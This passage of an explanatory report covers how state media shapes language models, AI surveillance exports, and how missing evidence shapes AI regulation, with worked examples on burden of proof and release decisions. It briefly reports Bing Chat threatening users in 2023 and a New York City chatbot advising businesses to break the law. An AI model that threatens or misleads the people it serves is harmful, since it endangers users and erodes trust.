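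Differences like this are hard to measure automatically. Qwen described a graph of infant mortality in twentieth-century China in English and Chinese, and both answers discussed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign. The English answer blamed government policies such as forced collectivisation, while the Chinese one emphasised famine and medical shortages. Software scored the difference between the two answers at only 0.08, on a scale where 0 means nearly identical and 1 means no overlap.

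An omission may also have an innocent cause. One DeepSeek model left out political details, but it was relatively small and may not have recognised what the pictures showed. ChatGPT also used more cautious language than Google's Gemini, so caution alone doesn't prove that a state is responsible. The evidence is much stronger when the need to avoid a subject appears in a model's reasoning, as it did with some of the Chinese models.

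### State media in other countries' models

A government can influence models that it doesn't regulate if it fills the internet with its own text and removes text by its critics. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied this in six steps. They first searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages that matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

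Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. The rest had spread to other sites, so a developer who excluded only those websites would miss most of the documents.

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same text in the models. They gave the models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media and checked whether the models could complete them. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the web. When members of the team later repeated the test, newer models completed the phrases substantially more often. Developers had therefore almost certainly trained on some of this text, though the test doesn't measure how much.

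To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team further trained Llama 2, a model with public weights, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the state, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other articles from state-controlled media had less effect, and ordinary web text had less still. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on the most scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

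This is good evidence of causation because the researchers chose the training text. However, Llama 2's original training data contained little Chinese, so a few thousand articles may have affected it more than they would affect a commercial model.

Waight and colleagues then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from, and chose the Chinese one as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time. The pattern also held for questions real users had asked.

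The difference between languages could have other explanations. People who write in Chinese may hold more favourable views of China even without state influence, and companies may train their models differently in each language. Finally, Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This too is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study settles the matter. Their case rests on the combined evidence, especially the experiment with Llama 2.

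Chatbots may mislead rulers in countries with a controlled press. If officials ask a foreign chatbot what the public thinks of them, its answer may partly repeat what their own newspapers wrote. Nobody has yet shown that this has changed a government decision.

### Surveillance exports

Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, and warn that it wants to monitor Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities abroad with models that can process their languages. There is much less evidence about what buyers do with exported systems. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies, using press releases, news reports and a public bibliography on AI surveillance. A company's chance of starting to export roughly tripled after it won a Chinese security contract in an area with recent unrest, which suggests that repression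 at home helps companies sell abroad.

Press releases and news reports probably miss many secret deals, and a record of a sale doesn't show how the buyer uses the product. A city might use the same cameras to find stolen cars and to follow journalists. To find out whether the technology reduces protests in the importing countries, researchers would have to repeat the study of Chinese prefectures there, but many of those governments publish less about their contracts.

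Companies outside China also supply this technology, including to China. The same bibliography includes an Israeli company's sale to Brazil's federal police and a German company's security system for a bridge in southern China. The American company Thermo Fisher Scientific supplied DNA sequencers to the police in Xinjiang while they were building a large system for processing residents' DNA.

### What a supplier can know

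Suppliers in democracies face similar questions about their own governments. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) describes a dispute that began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

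In August, another federal court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A Chinese company could hardly refuse the police in public and then win even a partial victory in court. But the American case concerned what the government might do with the technology, and the public still can't see what it actually does. Neither a refusal to accept limits nor a promise to respect them would prove whether the government is conducting mass surveillance.

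How much a supplier can see depends largely on where its model runs. The supplier may be able to read requests that a government sends to its servers, but it may see nothing if the model runs on a classified network. A developer that publishes its model's weights has no record of what others do with them. Several Chinese police forces have announced that they use DeepSeek's models, which they can run without DeepSeek's involvement. OpenAI's investigators believed that the surveillance tool they reported in 2025 ran on Meta's Llama, another model that anyone can download.

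Even complete records may not reveal the purpose of a request. A customer might ask a model to read 500 posts and list the people who are angry about fuel prices. A market researcher might want the list for a survey, while a police force might want it to make arrests. The supplier could tell these uses apart only by knowing who the customer was and what happened to the people on the list.

A supplier could try to enforce limits by monitoring use and withdrawing the model if the customer broke the agreement. But the majority of the appeals court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The control a company needs to enforce its terms may therefore be a reason for a government not to buy from it. Inspectors with security clearance who report to a court or legislature could check how an agency uses a model without giving the supplier that control,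 but Xinjiang has no independent court or legislature for them to report to.

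## How missing evidence shapes disputes over benefits and harms

People often have to make decisions about AI before the evidence is available. A health ministry may have to rule on a diagnostic chatbot when the only trials used older versions, or a legislature on a model that nobody outside the company has fully tested. Those who agree on every known fact can still disagree about what to do, because they make different guesses about the missing facts or disagree about who should have to supply them.

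### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that rules which treat decisions as either fully automated or not can discourage better kinds of oversight. For example, a company might make fewer errors if its staff concentrated on the doubtful cases, but it would have no reason to try this if the government required a person to check every automated decision. Rotterdam, which used a weak fraud model for four years, is an example of the harm that waiting can do.

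Waiting also helps only if somebody collects evidence in the meantime. If nobody records what happens to patients who get medical advice from chatbots, we will learn little about the effects of that advice in another ten years.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a company tries out a medical chatbot 1,000 times. It helps 50 people who would otherwise have gone without help and severely harms nobody. By the rule of three, the true rate of severe harm could still be as high as three per 1,000 uses. At that rate, the chatbot would help about 17 people for each one it severely harmed (50 ÷ 3). Release would then be worthwhile only if severely harming one person mattered less than helping about 17.

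Nobody has to assume the worst, though. An observer who started with no opinion about the rate would now expect about one severe harm per 1,000 uses. Someone who thinks critics must prove harm would point out that the trial found none. The verdict depends on which of these numbers people use and on how much weight they give to a severe harm:

| Who has the burden of proof | Severe harms assumed per 1,000 uses | If one counts for 10 people helped | If one counts for 30 | If one counts for 100 |
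|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics must prove harm | 0 | Release | Release | Release |
| Neither side | 1 | Release | Release | Don't release |
| The company must prove safety | 3 | Release | Don't release | Don't release |

The company could settle some of this by testing more. To satisfy someone who assumes the rate of severe harm is at its upper limit and gives one severe harm the same weight as helping 100 people, it would need about 6,000 trials without a severe harm. Suppose the extra trials delay release by five months, during which the public would have used the chatbot 500,000 times. If the chatbot is harmless, the delay leaves 25,000 people without help. If it causes three severe harms per 1,000 uses, the delay prevents 1,500 of them. Trials can't determine how many people must be helped to justify one severe harm, so some disagreement would remain even with perfect data.

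### Proof before release

Some people want developers to show that a system is safe before they release it. US senators debated a milder requirement in September 2026. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), companies would have to "demonstrate they are taking reasonable precautions", and the commerce secretary could ask for proof. Stan reports that the negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. So far, federal testing is voluntary under a June 2026 order that *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes.

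Anthropic has lobbied for a bill that would put more of the burden of proof on the government. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) says the bill would let the government shut down a model only if at least 50 people were at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or if the model might cause at least $1 billion in property damage. For a product with a billion users, 50 people would be one in 20 million. Ruling out a failure rate that high would take 60 million trials without a failure, so the government would usually need other evidence, such as an attack already under way.

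The best argument for requiring proof of safety before release is that dangerous systems can look safe for a long time. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions and then exploded after its tenth launch in 1986. Nine successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%, so the record was not good evidence that the shuttle was safe.

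Nobody can meet a literal demand for proof of safety, because no number of trials lowers the upper limit on the estimated risk to zero. A rule requiring such proof would keep every system off the market, including any that were much safer than what people use now. Asking for reasonable precautions avoids this problem, but a company can take them and still release a harmful product.

Another option is to let companies release what they like and make them pay for any damage they cause. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that David Sacks wants product liability, rather than a system of approvals, to discipline AI companies. The European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to show that the company was careless, but usually still has to show that the product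 was defective and caused the injury. That is difficult for someone who followed a chatbot's advice and kept no copy of the conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor also list uncertainty about causes as one of the limits of liability.

### Release with monitoring and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare for harm than try to predict it. They favour resilience, which they define, quoting other scholars, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Measures to build resilience include early warning systems, stronger defences against identified risks, protection for whistleblowers, and rules that require companies to report harm.

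Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a forecast that reasonable people reject. Part of their argument is that nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe from past cases, as an insurer does for car accidents, or calculate it from known rules, as a poker player does with the odds in a game. They add that nobody can reliably measure the benefits people lose when a government restricts AI.

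In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that adversaries can match the best models within months, so restrictions gain little time. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers may justify stopping companies from selling some products. They compare AI to the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. The solution then was to pay people to report flaws, build better browsers and repair software faster, while leaving internet access open.

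That history is encouraging only for damage that people can repair. A website can be restored the next day, but if a released model helped someone start an epidemic, the deaths could not be undone. Kapoor and Narayanan want to prevent such an epidemic with measures such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not AI was involved. But they describe governments' work on resilience so far as "underwhelming", and they accept that restricting access might help in the short run. Releasing powerful models before building these defences is therefore riskier than the policy they recommend.

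Gabe and Shimi (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*. They argue that society can no longer absorb technological shocks consistently, and that people find destructive uses of a technology more easily than constructive ones. Their examples, which include social media and junk food, show that societies can respond slowly, but it's less clear that they used to respond faster. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the Industrial Revolution also brought harsh working conditions and exploitation.

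### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think governments should begin with rules that produce evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it makes a labelling rule more urgent.

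They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models with the government, reporting on how people use them after release, and reporting serious incidents. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States only one. American states have since passed disclosure laws of their own. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a proposal for federal disclosure rules that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.

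Casper and colleagues present this partly as a criticism of a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". But both groups accept that drastic restrictions need more evidence than modest ones, and both want incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues mainly object that the article set vague goals for research and gave regulators no particular role in gathering evidence.

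California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, arguing that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The state then passed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that evidence should include simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. This seems right, because a government that counted only observed harms could not act on a new danger until someone had been hurt.

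Some of the people in this debate now work together. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that plans to measure specific benefits and harms of AI. Its plans include repeated tests of whether AI can do open-ended research, which would give early warning if AI began to speed up its own development.

Process rules are much less burdensome than bans, but they don't protect anyone while evidence is being gathered. Evidence also doesn't guarantee a response, as the Belfer Center's study of outside findings showed. Agreeing on a response in advance can make it more likely. For example, a hospital could announce before a trial that it will withdraw a chatbot if reviewers confirm two severe harms. People who disagree about whether the chatbot is dangerous might still accept that rule.

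### When a call for evidence means delay

Companies can also call for evidence to avoid rules. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965, during the debate over tobacco, to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped organise its campaign of denial. Green later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

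Similar statements about AI aren't wrong just because tobacco's defenders once made them. Someone who wants evidence before a ban may be protecting a business, or may be right that the ban would do no good. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 2024 article's authors had commercial ties that it didn't disclose, and that a later note mentioned unlisted affiliations without naming them. These ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

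When evidence is missing, it helps to ask who controls it. A company that keeps its chatbot's failure rate secret cannot fairly fault its critics for lacking data. Similarly, the scarcity of evidence that cities' AI systems discriminate may mean only that nobody has been able to check, because most cities disclose less about their systems than Rotterdam did.

Scholars also worry about "information capture", in which companies gain influence by submitting more technical material than regulators or other groups can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 potential US regulations and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the rest. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and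 legal sources.

This is good evidence that companies don't dominate public comments by citing more studies. But Tran and colleagues measured only what people cited in public, so companies may still have more influence through private lobbying or by funding research. The results also fit a different concern, that the businesses that know the most about AI systems share little of that knowledge with regulators.

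### What people see and what they miss

Someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot usually closes the window, while someone who gets a dangerous one may end up in the news. Incident databases built from news reports share this bias toward harms. Benefits are even harder to notice when they consist of something not happening. Waymo estimates that its cars have had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but nobody can identify the people who escaped injury, while anyone can film a driverless car in a closed lane.

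Many harms are just as hard to see. A student who relies on AI may take years to notice a loss of skill. Other harms fall on people who never used the system, such as someone whose photograph a stranger turns into a fake nude, or a welfare recipient flagged by a model.

Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure. Casper and colleagues note that training a language model not to insult a group of people is fairly easy, but that models still show subtler biases afterwards. Western discussions of fairness often centre on race and gender, so a test based on them could miss caste discrimination in India.

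Developers choose which results to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft worked on a fix but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies may also avoid recording problems, in which case a disclosure law can't reveal them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email describing a possible design flaw could help the other side in a lawsuit.

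Missing evidence can greatly distort the apparent ratio of benefits to harms. Suppose an AI system helps 10,000 people and harms 100, a ratio of 100 to one. If the public hears about 1% of the people helped and half of those harmed, it will know of 100 helped and 50 harmed, a ratio of two to one. If it instead hears about half of those helped and 1% of those harmed, it will know of 5,000 helped and one harmed, a ratio of 5,000 to one.

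### The cost of not deploying

Keeping a useful system off the market can also hurt people. In announcing their new organisation, Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If a ban moved a million miles of city trips from Waymo's cars to average human drivers, there would be about three more injury crashes, based on Waymo's figures. The people hurt would probably blame the other driver rather than the ban.

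The loss from delaying an AI system is harder to estimate when its benefit is uncertain. Results from the Kenyan trial of AI Consult pointed towards a benefit but could not rule out a small harm. A clinic that waits for proof is therefore more likely to miss a benefit than to avoid a harm, though it may do neither.

Deciding not to deploy a system doesn't always keep people from using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that people often ask chatbots about taxes and welfare because the rules are complicated and governments have been slow to offer such services. An official chatbot that makes some mistakes could still be an improvement if people would otherwise use one that makes more. But moving too fast can also do harm. New York City launched a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such failures reduce public trust in government.

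### An office tool, a medical device and a police system

Suppose a tool for summarising meetings, a device that reads heart scans and a police system that flags suspects each complete 1,000 trials without a severe failure. The upper limit on the failure rate is the same for all three, but it still makes sense to hold them to different standards, partly because some mistakes are easier to undo than others.

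The invented chatbot shows how much the ability to stop is worth. Say that one severe harm counts for 40 people helped, and that the chatbot is equally likely to be harmless or to cause three severe harms per 1,000 uses. Over 100,000 uses, a harmless chatbot would help 5,000 people. A harmful one would also help 5,000, but its 300 severe harms would count for 12,000, a net loss of 7,000. If nobody can reverse the release, the average result is

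(5,000 − 7,000) ÷ 2 = −1,000

so the company shouldn't release it. If the company can discover the problem and withdraw the chatbot after 10,000 uses, the loss from a harmful one shrinks to 700, and the average becomes

(5,000 − 700) ÷ 2 = +2,150

which favours release, even though neither the evidence nor the weight given to a severe harm has changed. This works only if the company finds out in time. A harmful chatbot would cause about 30 severe harms in those 10,000 uses. If people report only 1% of them, the company will probably hear of none and keep going.

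Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it. Even when a company can withdraw a product, doing so does not help the people it has already harmed.

The office tool is the easiest case because someone who was at the meeting can correct a bad summary, and the employer can cancel the subscription next month. Trying the tool and watching for problems is a reasonable way to learn whether it works. The employer should be more careful if it plans to dismiss the staff who could resume the work, or if the tool can delete files or send emails.

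Recalling a medical device cannot reverse deaths caused by missed diagnoses, which is a strong reason to run a trial before widespread use. But patients can also die during the delay, so doctors may reasonably accept more uncertainty about a device when the alternative is no diagnosis at all. Patients can consent to the risk, and hospitals can record the outcomes.

The police system needs the most evidence before anyone uses it. The people it flags haven't agreed to take part and may never learn why officers stopped them. Its mistakes can also reinforce themselves, because officers who mostly search flagged people will find most offences among them, and a new version trained on those results will flag similar people again. A later government can also use a surveillance system for purposes its predecessor never intended, and in an authoritarian state no independent court can stop it. A police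 force should therefore have to show that such a system is accurate, and give people a way to challenge it, before using it on the public.

These standards should depend more on the task than on the sector. Narayanan and Kapoor object to labelling whole fields such as insurance or hiring "high-risk", because the same field can include both automated decisions about people and software that reads scanned text. A police force that wants AI to summarise its own staff meetings needs about as much evidence as any other office using AI for that purpose.
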